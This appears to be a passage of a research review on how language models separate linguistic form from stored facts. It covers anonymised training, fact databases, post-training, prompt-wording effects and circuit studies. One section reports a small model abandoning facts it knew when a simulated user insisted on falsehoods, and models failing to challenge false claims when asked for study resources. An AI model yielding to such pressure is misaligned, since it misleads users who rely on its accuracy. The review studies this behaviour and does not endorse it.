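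The program replaced the names of people, places, organisations, products, events, laws, languages and creative works with placeholders. Each name kept the same placeholder within a document but not across documents, so a model could follow who did what in an article but could not collect facts about anyone across articles. The models had 135 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 billion to 20 billion tokens. Because this is little text by current standards, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned every model on practice questions for each test.

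The knowledgeless models had almost no closed-book recall. They answered between 0.4% and 3.9% of questions correctly on two factual question sets, compared with between 11% and 40% for the ordinary models. Language understanding held up on SuperGLUE, a collection of reading and inference tasks, where a knowledgeless model with a billion parameters averaged 65.8 and its ordinary counterpart averaged 64.4. The knowledgeless model did clearly worse on only one of the seven tasks, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

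The size of the effect depended on how many names the program replaced:

| Share of detected names replaced | Closed-book questions | Factual tasks with a text to read | Common-sense tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 43.1 | 55.6 |
| 50% | 20.9 | 44.5 | 55.9 |
| 75% | 9.0 | 47.3 | 58.4 |
| 100% | 2.9 | 48.1 | 60.8 |

The knowledgeless models were also better at using documents. When a search engine supplied Wikipedia passages for one set of questions, a knowledgeless model scored 44.9 and its twin scored 35.7. The knowledgeless model also declined to answer more often (19% compared with 11%). Models trained without facts to recall seem to rely more on the text they are given.

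Removing facts after a model has learned them worked much less well. When Cohen and colleagues continued training an ordinary model on anonymised text, its closed-book score fell only from 34.1 to 28.5. Later training on text without names evidently erases little of what the model has already stored.

Part of the collapse in closed-book performance may come from the test itself, because the standard procedure also anonymised the test questions, and nobody could say from memory where "Person74" was born. Still, a model that had hardly ever seen real names in training would have little to recall about them even if the questions included them.

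The anonymisation was also incomplete. In a manual check of 50 documents, the program had missed 10–13% of names. Cohen and colleagues deliberately left dates and numbers in place because they thought the text would make less sense without them. The models could therefore learn that a date follows "was born on", and even which years are likely, but not whose date it was. They are close to the writer in the Holtby example who knows the template and none of the facts. However, they could not learn which names suit a Hull-born botanist or a Korean actor, and a convincing biography needs that too.

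SuperGLUE measures comprehension, so a good score is evidence that the model learned grammar, word meanings and simple inference, but not that it could write a convincing obituary or reference list. Whether it learned the templates of such genres still needs to be tested directly.

### Moving facts into a database

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues at Cornell University (2025) separated facts from language differently, by keeping the names but not rewarding the model for memorising details. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* uses the example of a sentence about Napoleon's birth. It is general knowledge that a person has a mother, a birthday and a birthplace, and this helps with any biography. The date, the town of Ajaccio and the name Letizia Bonaparte are specific to Napoleon. The method leaves general knowledge in the model's weights and moves specific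 facts to a database. The group's later work calls such systems limited memory language models.

The method has three steps. First, a language model marks specific facts in the training text and stores each one as a subject, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769. Next, a new model trains on text in which a database lookup comes before each marked fact. The training loss skips the value that the lookup returns, so the model learns when to query the database and how to continue the sentence, but is not trained to predict the value itself. Finally, when the trained model writes, it queries the database wherever it needs such a fact and copies in the answer. Applied to the Holtby biography, this procedure would train the model to predict the words in plain type but not most of those in bold.

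Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to 382 million parameters on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with 54.6 million facts in the database. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) improved the lookup. Its model uses its internal state as the query instead of writing one in words, and the database stores any factual phrase, not only facts in the fixed three-part format. They trained models of 135 million and 360 million parameters and built a Wikipedia database of about 240 million entries.

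The table gives the results for the larger model in each study. FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supports. In T-REx, the model completes a factual statement. PopQA consists of questions about obscure subjects, and SimpleQA of deliberately difficult factual questions.

| Study and test | Ordinary model | With the database | Database switched off |
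|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Feldman and colleagues, FactScore | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |
| Feldman and colleagues, T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| Feldman and colleagues, PopQA | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| Feldman and colleagues, SimpleQA | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |

With the database, these small models did as well as much larger ones on some tests. The 382-million-parameter model's FactScore was close to the 34.0 of Llama 2 7B, which has about 18 times as many parameters. The SimpleQA score of 21.2 is similar to that of GPT-4o mini and higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, neither of which had a database. In both Cornell studies, the models with databases scored about the same as the ordinary models on standard language-understanding tests.

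The drop from the middle column to the last shows that the models depend on the database. Comparing the last column with the ordinary model is a better test of whether the weights hold fewer facts, but its results are less clear-cut. On SimpleQA and PopQA the two scores are close, because ordinary models of this size learn so few of these facts that there was hardly anything to remove. On Feldman and colleagues' biographies, the model with its database switched off was more accurate than the ordinary one. It may have written vaguer sentences with fewer details to get wrong, though this is a guess.

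The strongest evidence of a real reduction comes from T-REx, where scores were 13.5 and 18.9 points lower than those of the ordinary models. Even there, the remaining score need not come from stored knowledge. One item is "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian ___", and a model that has learned only the usual form of biographies might well fill the blank with "actor", which counts as correct.

The database also lets developers delete facts cleanly. Zhao and colleagues used a benchmark with 200 invented authors, in which a model must forget some of them and keep everything else. Deleting the relevant database entries achieved this with no loss of general performance, while the best method that retrains the weights made the model worse at other things. So a developer can design a model to keep form and facts separate, but in an ordinary model they share the same weights and are hard to separate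 after training.

Feldman and colleagues found that their model still made mistakes on PopQA with the database, mostly because it retrieved the wrong entry. It less often failed to look anything up, and it rarely misused a correct entry. Forcing a lookup before every answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points, so the model had not fully learned when to look up a fact.

All the models in these removal experiments are far smaller than current frontier models and were trained on far less text. The results establish that a model can learn a good deal of language without learning many facts, but not that large models could give up factual memory with so little loss. Advanced work in law or medicine depends on knowing many specific things at once, and the Cornell groups have not tested their approach on complex reasoning. The database also covers facts about named things much better than it covers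 explanations or arguments.

### Is post-training only about style?

Pretraining teaches a model both form and facts, but some researchers have argued that post-training mostly teaches form. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training teaches it which format to use with users. If so, post-training should need only a small number of examples.

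"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 examples, selected or written for quality and a consistent style. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with an earlier OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning.

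This is good evidence that a model can learn an assistant's style from very few examples. It is weaker evidence about facts, because the workers gave overall preferences and did not check individual claims. Raters have also liked models trained to imitate ChatGPT, even though these were much less accurate than ChatGPT.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead used tests with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned several Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples and had GPT-4o sort the errors. On mathematics and two-step reasoning questions, errors of style and format levelled off after about 100 examples. Reasoning errors kept falling with more examples, up to the full training set of 7,500 in mathematics.

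One experiment compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the answers using LIMA's own instructions, it preferred those of the less accurate LIMA version 84.4% of the time and those of the mathematics version 0.24% of the time.

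These results contradict the broad version of the hypothesis, since post-training improved more than style. But the improvement was in reasoning, and a model can learn to break a problem into steps without learning new facts.

### Two attempts to define "superficial"

Part of the dispute comes from the vagueness of terms such as "knowledge" and "format". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) proposed a definition of "superficial" based on the network's structure. A language model processes its input through many layers, and a final layer scores each possible next token. The paper counts a change as superficial if the final layer alone could produce it. Such a change can alter the choice of words, but not how the model combines information from different parts of the text.

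In one experiment, researchers trained only the final layer of the base version of Llama 2 to imitate the chat version. The retrained model matched the chat model's results on toxic and unsafe requests. It recovered an average of 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. The base and chat models' predictions had differed most in the first ten or so tokens of an answer, and the new final layer removed almost all of that difference.

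In one of their examples, a customer buys three kinds of pastry. The base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new final layer, it began "To find the total cost", as the chat model did, and correctly calculated the cost of each kind as $204, $160 and $330, but it gave the sum as $894 instead of $694. The new layout improved the reasoning by leading the model to work out each part separately, but it did not prevent the addition error.

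The example also shows why it is hard to separate style from substance by measuring accuracy. A change of format can raise the number of correct answers by helping the model use information it already has. This may explain part of the gain on TruthfulQA, since a more careful tone makes it easier to avoid a popular falsehood. The gain does not show that the final layer contained new facts.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of the hypothesis based on program length. *C*(*T_δ*) is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches score *δ* on task *T*, and *C*(*T_δ* | *θ*) is that length when the program may also use a model with weights *θ*. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that for many difficult tasks, *C*(*T_δ*) is large and *C*(*T_δ* | *θ*) is small. The program includes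 everything needed to adapt the model, such as a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, in compressed form.

Some very short programs worked well. The base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph, raised the score of one of them, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little. For two smaller models, the base versions often needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach their best scores, while the post-trained versions got close to theirs with about a kilobyte.

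On this account, the findings of Raghavendra and colleagues are consistent with the hypothesis. They show that the last few points of performance need more information than the first, and the definition allows for this because it includes the target score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reject the restriction to the final layer, because other short programs performed much better than changes to that layer.

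Their definition depends on the length of the shortest program, which nobody can compute, so every figure is an upper limit. They also could not estimate how long a program would have to be without the model, which the comparison requires. Their models had been post-trained on practice problems from the mathematics and instruction-following tests, which may explain some of the drop in program length.

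Their main tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, none of which measures recall of specific facts. If the base model has never seen the birthdays, each one takes 8.5 bits, so a program of 4,358 bits could supply at most about 510 of them, even if it contained nothing else. A short program can teach a model to answer in the right format or to use an ability it already has, but it cannot supply a large number of missing facts.

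### Adding new facts after pretraining

Developers can try to supply the missing facts by fine-tuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and co-authors fine-tuned a model on factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned new facts much more slowly than facts that agreed with its earlier training. Its errors on other questions increased roughly in proportion to the number of new facts it had learned.

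This could happen because the model learns a habit of answering unfamiliar questions confidently, as the Berkeley and DeepMind experiments suggest, or because learning new facts damages the old ones.

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on biographies of new people in a synthetic set-up, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial fall.

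The attention patterns barely changed during this collapse, so the model still used the name correctly to look up facts. The damage was probably to the stored facts themselves, in the transformer's feed-forward layers, which seem to hold associations between names and attributes. A toy network with no attention, which had to link random keys to random values, showed the same behaviour.

Fine-tuning on people already in the model's training data did not cause the sudden loss. In one experiment, that data covered about 8,000 people often and about 120,000 others rarely, and the model got about half of the second group's attributes right. Fine-tuning on that group raised the figure to nearly 70%. This suggests that fine-tuning is a safer way to reinforce weakly learned facts than to add new ones, although the evidence comes from a tiny model with nothing else to learn.

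Raghavendra and colleagues tried to teach Llama 3 8B about 100 news events from after March 2023, the end of its training data. Each event came with a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a question that needed one more step, such as who that artist's father is. They taught the events either to the base model or to a version that they had first fine-tuned on two-step reasoning, using no recent facts. The figures are the percentage of correct answers:

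| Model and method | Direct question | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before learning the events | 8 | 12 |
| Base model, fine-tuned on the events | 65 | 37 |
| Base model, event in the prompt | 49 | 34 |
| Reasoning-trained model, before learning the events | 32 | 27 |
| Reasoning-trained model, fine-tuned on the events | 81 | 55 |
| Reasoning-trained model, event in the prompt | 86 | 71 |

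Post-training can therefore add facts, contrary to the strict form of the superficial alignment hypothesis. But the models were fine-tuned on the direct questions themselves, so the scores of 65 and 81 measure how well they remembered training examples. The two-step questions are a better test of usable knowledge, and on those the reasoning-trained model did best when it could read about the event in the prompt. Both fine-tuned models still invented details of the events, though the reasoning-trained model did so less often.

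## Prompt experiments: changing the wording while keeping the fact fixed

Researchers can ask about the same fact in different ways to find out whether a model lacks the fact or only produces it under certain wordings. Suppose a model gives Maren Holtby's birthday correctly when asked directly, then writes a different date in a biography. A guess would be right only about once in 365 tries, so the model has almost certainly stored the birthday, and something about the biography task kept the model from using it.

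### Sentence patterns that override meaning

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether a model can come to rely on the grammatical pattern of a prompt instead of its meaning. They define a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?", for example, is an adverb, a verb, a name and a past participle. The table shows their five versions of a prompt, with the share of facts that a 13-billion-parameter model completed correctly:

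| Version | Example | Usual pattern for the subject area | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: wording from training | Where is Paris located? | 94% | 40% |
| Synonym: same pattern and meaning | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 93% | 42% |
| Antonym: same pattern, key words reversed | Where is Paris undefined? | 93% | 56% |
| Disfluent: same pattern, random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13% | 24% |
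| Paraphrase: same meaning, different pattern | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 84% | 50% |

The Paris questions only illustrate the idea. In the experiment, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. They gave each subject area, such as countries or genres, a single sentence pattern. A fact about a country read like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". A fact about a genre was worded just as vaguely but followed a different pattern. The models then had to fill in the name at the end of new sentences.

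Replacing key words with antonyms had almost no effect on accuracy. The post-trained versions of the three models completed 90–93% of those sentences correctly, compared with 92–94% with the exact wording. Putting the same fact into another area's pattern lowered accuracy by 41 to 54 percentage points. Results for the base versions were similar.

The antonym result is weaker evidence than it looks. In the antonym version of the country sentence, places "lack a superficial detachment" with their countries, and the two negatives more or less cancel out. A model that had only memorised that Paris goes with France would also pass. The drop between patterns is more informative, because such a model would answer "France" in any pattern.

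Even the drop has a fairly innocent explanation. Every training sentence stated only a vague association, so the pattern was the main clue to which fact belonged in it. When Shaib and colleagues put Catalonia into the pattern they had used for types of thing, a model answered "province" instead of "Spain", which is sensible if that pattern means "what kind of thing is this?" The experiment shows that a model can learn to use a sentence pattern to decide what belongs in a slot. It does not measure how much models rely on patterns rather than meaning in ordinary text, where words such as "born in" and "capital of" also identify the fact.

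A sentence pattern was usually not enough to produce the right answer without recognisable words. The paper opens with a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but in the fine-tuning experiments the models completed only 7–28% of such nonsense sentences correctly. Larger models completed more paraphrases correctly, from 53% at 1 billion parameters to 84% at 13 billion. Plain rephrasing had no significant effect on the models that Calderon and colleagues tested, which had learned their facts from natural text. A fact may become tied to one pattern because the model has seen it only in that pattern.

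Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models as released, using tasks other than factual recall. One task was judging whether a short message was positive, negative or neutral. They divided the prompts into those a model had answered correctly in the original wording and those it had not, then replaced words with synonyms. On the reworded prompts, GPT-4o scored 69% in the first group and 36% in the second, OLMo-2 7B scored 85% and 48%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% in both. Part of this difference comes from the method, since a prompt that a model has already failed is likely to be hard in any wording. OLMo-2 is also the only one of these models known to have trained on these prompts.

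### Right in a short answer, wrong in a long one

A larger change of form is to ask for several facts in one piece of writing. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested this on 600 Wikipedia topics, half from the most-viewed pages and half from the least-viewed. For each topic, 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered five short questions and one long question that asked for the same five facts together. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the answers.

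Most models got 30–50% of the facts right, and all but the two smallest did better on the short questions. For 73–78% of facts, a model's short and long answers were either both right or both wrong. For most of the rest, the short answer was right and the long one was wrong. For example, a model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it but get it wrong when writing about his life.

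Some of the disagreement probably comes from marking errors. Gemini's verdicts matched a human annotator's on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones. If its mistakes on the two formats are independent, the true disagreement rate is about 17% rather than the measured 25%, so the correctness of roughly one fact in six still depended on the format.

Agreement between the formats did not indicate that an answer was reliable either. In every model, more facts were wrong in both formats than right in both, by 1 to 51 percentage points, and asking for a fact separately would not have corrected those errors.

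Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, and correct answers tended to come in runs. The next fact was correct 57% of the time after four correct facts, but only 24% of the time after three errors. Ul Islam and colleagues interpret the runs as momentum, with each success or error making another more likely. But a model that has just given four correct facts is probably writing about a well-known topic, so the mix of popular and obscure pages could produce much the same pattern without momentum.

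### Recognising a fact without producing it

A yes-or-no question includes a proposed answer, so the model only has to judge whether it is correct. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) compared this ability with the ability to produce the fact. They invented 150 facts, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten sentences expressing each one. They then fine-tuned two sizes of model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2). At each stage, the models had to name the cure, accept Hoibalbali when it appeared as the proposed answer, and reject a wrong cure.

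All eight models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. At some stages a model recognised facts at a rate well above the 50% expected from guessing but produced almost none. Most models later closed this gap, but the smaller Phi-4 never did. When Davidson and colleagues continued training on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences, production collapsed, while recognition declined much more slowly. The training loss did not indicate when the gap opened or closed.

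To see whether large commercial models behave similarly, they asked about stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. GPT-5.4 gave the correct answer to 45% of the questions and correctly judged 73% of proposed answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct answer to 65% and correctly judged 83%.

These averages exaggerate the difference, because guessing helps much more with a yes-or-no question than with a closing price. A model that knew 46% of the facts and flipped a coin for the rest would judge 46% + 27% = 73% of proposals correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 73%, and it produced 45% of the facts. By the same calculation, Gemini's score of 83% corresponds to knowing 66% of the facts, and it produced 65%. On average, then, each model recognised about as many facts as it could produce.

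The models recognised facts they had learned moderately well more often than they produced them. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score half the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Corrected for guessing, its recognition rate was about 68%. Even this may not depend on recall of the exact score, because the false scores were off by up to ten points and a rough memory of the game could be enough to reject some of them.

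Recognition can also rest on familiarity alone. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to replace an old one, the models produced the new answer but still accepted both. The commercial models made a similar error with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the same position in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. A model may therefore accept a true statement because it has learned to associate the names in it, even if it hasn't learned when or how they are related.

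### How the rest of the conversation affects an answer

The prompts so far differ in how the question is phrased. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) kept the final question the same and changed the conversation before it. They began with facts that a model had given correctly when asked in two wordings. A simulated user then insisted on a false answer in up to four increasingly forceful messages. Once the model accepted the falsehood, the researchers saved the conversation, edited copies of it and asked the original question again.

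Llama 3.2 3B accepted the false answer for 300 of the 313 facts it had known. In a controlled follow-up with 46 such cases, the outcome depended heavily on what remained of the conversation:

| Conversation before the final question | Correct answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the user's false claims | 16 |
| Only the model's original correct answer and the question that prompted it | 32 |
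| Only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| Nothing | 41 |

The model had not lost the facts, since it recovered most of them when the argument was removed. The difference between the full conversation and the neutral one was statistically significant for this model but not for the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same test, so the weakness may be specific to this one small model.

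How the user phrased the false claim mattered too. Dutta and colleagues tried 12 new phrasings of a single challenge. On average, these changed the answers of three small models 13 to 29 percentage points less often than the standard phrasing did. Rewording the factual question had no significant effect. In 47 cases where Llama had changed its answer after ordinary disagreement, it then answered 24 correctly in the original wording and 29 in a new one.

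Dutta and colleagues also found that a few apparent losses of knowledge were really problems of form. Their strict marking rejected eight answers from one DeepSeek model in a fresh conversation, but three of those answers contained the correct name in a full sentence instead of the required short answer.

The purpose of a request can have a similar effect, even when the prompt contains no argument. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on false statements in five languages. Some prompts asked whether a statement was true, and others asked for study resources or academic papers about it. Most models challenged the falsehood less often when asked for resources or papers, although the two Qwen 3.5 models showed little difference. Overall, 65.3% of responses to these requests contained some challenge to the false statement, but many of the challenges were indirect or mixed with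 praise. A model that can identify an error when asked to check a statement may still help a student find reading on it without mentioning the error.

### Correct content in poor Upper Sorbian

In all these cases the form is good and the content is wrong. This pattern alone doesn't show that form and facts are separate, because facts might just be harder. A pupil who can add but not divide may have a single ability that is enough for addition but not for division. Cases where the content is right and the form is wrong would rule out this explanation. The evidence from brain damage that Mahowald and colleagues cite includes failures of both kinds, with aphasia affecting form and semantic dementia affecting content.

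In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) found such a reverse case in Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language with around 25,000 speakers in Germany. They gave nine open models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, in the form "subject, relation, object", and asked them to write the facts as natural sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian. Another model, Kimi K3, scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the list and, separately, for fluency.

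The two largest models, Qwen3.5 122B and gpt-oss-120b, averaged 4.97 for faithfulness in English and 4.85 in Upper Sorbian. Their fluency scores fell much further, from about 4.43 to 3.53. In Upper Sorbian, they still conveyed nearly all the facts, but in noticeably worse prose. Upper Sorbian made up a quarter of the data but half of the texts that were faithful but not fluent.

The small models scored only 1.43 for faithfulness in Upper Sorbian, but this score partly measures form, not only content. Answers also lost marks for being in the wrong language or for copying lists without turning them into sentences, so a model that reproduced every fact in Czech would have been marked down.

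The 0.9-point drop in fluency is large enough that some of it is probably real, but its size is less certain than its direction. None of the human annotators spoke Upper Sorbian, though they knew Czech or Slovak well enough to check the facts. Kimi also scored fluency about half a point lower than the annotators did, and this gap varied between languages.

In the same study, Kochelka and colleagues made false versions of the lists by swapping in other names, dates and places of the same type. This lowered faithfulness by only 0.05 points and fluency by 0.07. The models put false facts into sentences almost as well as true ones, which is another sign that fluent wording does not depend on true content. Exceptions occurred occasionally, as when the list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and Llama 4 Scout wrote the real year, 1620.

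Together with ordinary cases of hallucination, the Upper Sorbian result shows that form does not always come more easily than content. It does not show that a model uses separate mechanisms for them, because a single general ability could succeed at the easy part of each task and fail at the hard part. In the Upper Sorbian task, the models only had to copy the facts from the prompt, which is much easier than remembering them, but they had to write in a language much harder than English. A closer match to the evidence from brain damage would be a model that answers factual questions from memory correctly in broken Upper Sorbian and incorrectly in good English, or a change inside one model that harms form but not recall.

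### Unreliable retrieval or missing facts

Most of these experiments can be read as evidence about retrieval alone. They count a fact as a case of disagreement only if the model got it right at least once, so they select facts that the model has stored. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) similarly argues that a hallucination can come from failing to retrieve, compare or apply a fact as well as from not having it. Calderon and colleagues go further, treating recall as the main bottleneck. In their tests, failures to recall encoded facts accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors and an even larger share of stronger models' errors.

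ul Islam and colleagues looked for signs of different retrieval inside four small Qwen models. They switched off components one at a time to find which ones each answer needed. When both the short and the long answer were correct, the two sets of components overlapped by 31.6% on average, compared with 27.2% when only one was correct. Six such measures of similarity together predicted which facts would agree with 76% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The difference is modest, and some of it may arise simply because a right and a wrong answer contain different words.

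Failed retrieval probably explains a smaller share of errors on facts rarer than the Wikipedia facts in Calderon and colleagues' test. The commercial models that Davidson and colleagues tested produced almost no correct numbers for lottery draws from the early 2000s and were also poor at recognising them, as we would expect if the models lacked those facts. Many answers in ul Islam and colleagues' test were wrong in both formats. These errors are harder to classify, because the models might have answered some of the questions correctly with a third wording.

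The two readings also imply different remedies. In Calderon and colleagues' study, reasoning helped the models recall facts they had failed to recall directly. Davidson and colleagues found no such benefit when they raised the reasoning setting from low to medium: GPT-5.4 still produced 45% of the answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 65% to 64%. They did not test the models with reasoning switched off, so the low setting may already have provided most of the benefit. A model can also reason its way to a band's name from its city and the clubs it played in more easily than to a closing price, which has few connections to anything else the model knows.

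If the problem is retrieval, a model can write fluently without retrieving the fact, and whether it retrieves the fact can depend on how the prompt is worded. A developer who wants to know what a model has stored therefore needs to test several wordings of the question, and one who wants users to get the fact needs to test the wordings they will actually use.

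## Circuit studies: whether grammar and fact recall use different parts of the network

The prompt experiments did not establish whether a model uses separate mechanisms for form and facts. Researchers can test this more directly by changing some of the network's internal activity and checking which abilities remain.

### How researchers find a circuit

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Every component takes the sum of earlier components' outputs as input and adds its own output, so each one is connected to all the later ones. A circuit is a small set of these connections that is enough to perform a given task when the rest of the network is disabled.

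Hanna and colleagues find circuits by using pairs of inputs. To study subject-verb agreement, they pair "The keys on the cabinet", which needs a plural verb such as "are", with "The key on the cabinet". The score, *m*, is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on both inputs and record the activity of every component.
2. Estimate how far the score for "keys" would fall if a connection carried the activity from the "key" run instead. Testing each connection separately would take far too long, so they approximate all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to small changes.
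3. Keep the connections with the largest effects, replace the activity on all the others, and check whether the model still prefers "are".

They measure success by faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that the circuit preserves:

> *F* = (*m_C* − *m*_∅) / (*m* − *m*_∅)

Here *m_C* is the score with only the circuit intact, and *m*_∅ is the score with all activity replaced. If the whole model scores 0.8, the circuit scores 0.56, and full replacement gives −0.8, then *F* is 1.36 / 1.6, or 0.85. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with an *F* of at least 0.85.

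Some earlier studies set a component's activity to zero and looked for a drop in performance. This is weaker evidence because activity is rarely zero in normal use, and the unnatural value can itself hurt performance. A drop also shows only that the component was necessary for the task, not that the researchers had found every necessary component.

### The usual account of fact recall

Suppose a model has to complete "Maren Holtby was born in the city of". According to Kevin Meng, Mor Geva and their co-authors, who studied GPT models in 2022 and 2023, early attention heads first gather the parts of the name at its last token. Feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers then add stored information about the person, such as a profession and a birthplace. Later attention heads pick out the relevant attribute, here the birthplace, and copy it to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts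 the next word. Zucchet and colleagues' small models seem to have developed a similar mechanism during their training plateau.

Much of the evidence comes from causal tracing. Researchers add noise to the name in the prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore the original activity of one component at one token. If the right answer becomes more likely again, that component was carrying useful information.

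*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, restoring the early feed-forward blocks at the end of the name had a large effect, as the usual account predicts. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring the early attention layers had the larger effect.

Their other tests only partly agreed. When they restored the name but kept those attention layers in their noisy state, performance hardly fell. They blamed the method and instead set the output of five layers at a time to zero, which again pointed to attention. But Hanna and colleagues warn about this kind of intervention, and the Qwen and DeepSeek results are not independent. The evidence that Qwen looks up facts differently is therefore suggestive at best, but it makes the role of the feed-forward blocks the least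 certain part of the account.

There is stronger evidence that models gather the name and later copy the attribute. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports both steps in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for basketball players, films, cities and songs. The researchers ran the models on unknown names, inserted activity from runs on known names, and recorded where this restored the right prediction.

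The account describes successful recall, but a model can answer correctly without recalling the fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) separates exact recall from shallow heuristics and guesses, and reports that causal tracing gives different results for each. Tracing results averaged over recalled facts and guesses, such as a nationality inferred from a name, may not accurately describe either.

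### Do grammar and facts have separate circuits?

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits in five base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Their five formal tasks were subject-verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she" to match a noun, using "ever" and "never" correctly, forming the plural of an invented word such as "trult", and completing sentences such as "Roses are a type of". The functional tasks were working out who received an object, tracking which box holds what, remembering the colours of objects, choosing an end date for a war that falls after its start date, and matching countries with capitals.

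If a model had one system for form and another for everything else, circuits for the formal tasks should share many connections with each other and few with the functional circuits. Hanna and colleagues measured overlap as the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. They also ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured its faithfulness there. The table gives the medians:

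| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The overlap results give little support to the idea of a single system for form. Formal circuits shared only slightly more connections with each other than with functional ones. The largest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which are almost the same task. Every circuit included all the feed-forward blocks. Removing the connections common to every circuit shrank them by at least half, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

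The two groups of tasks do separate on the faithfulness measure. When Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group. The separation was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections. In the journal version, published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, they conclude that formal tasks probably share a set of mechanisms, though no single task necessarily needs all of them.

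The two measures differ because overlap counts every connection equally, while faithfulness depends on how much each connection contributes to performing the task. Suppose two circuits have 1,000 connections each and share 200. Their overlap is 200 out of 1,800, or 0.11, whichever connections they share. Each circuit may still perform the other's task fairly well if those 200 contribute most of the performance on both tasks, but not if they contribute little.

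Faithfulness is probably the better guide to whether two tasks rely on the same mechanism, but it is also flawed, because a circuit can score well on another task partly by leaving out components that normally hurt performance on that task. The median score between formal tasks is only 0.11, so a circuit for one typically preserves about a ninth of the model's performance on another. Even the formal tasks therefore mostly need their own connections.

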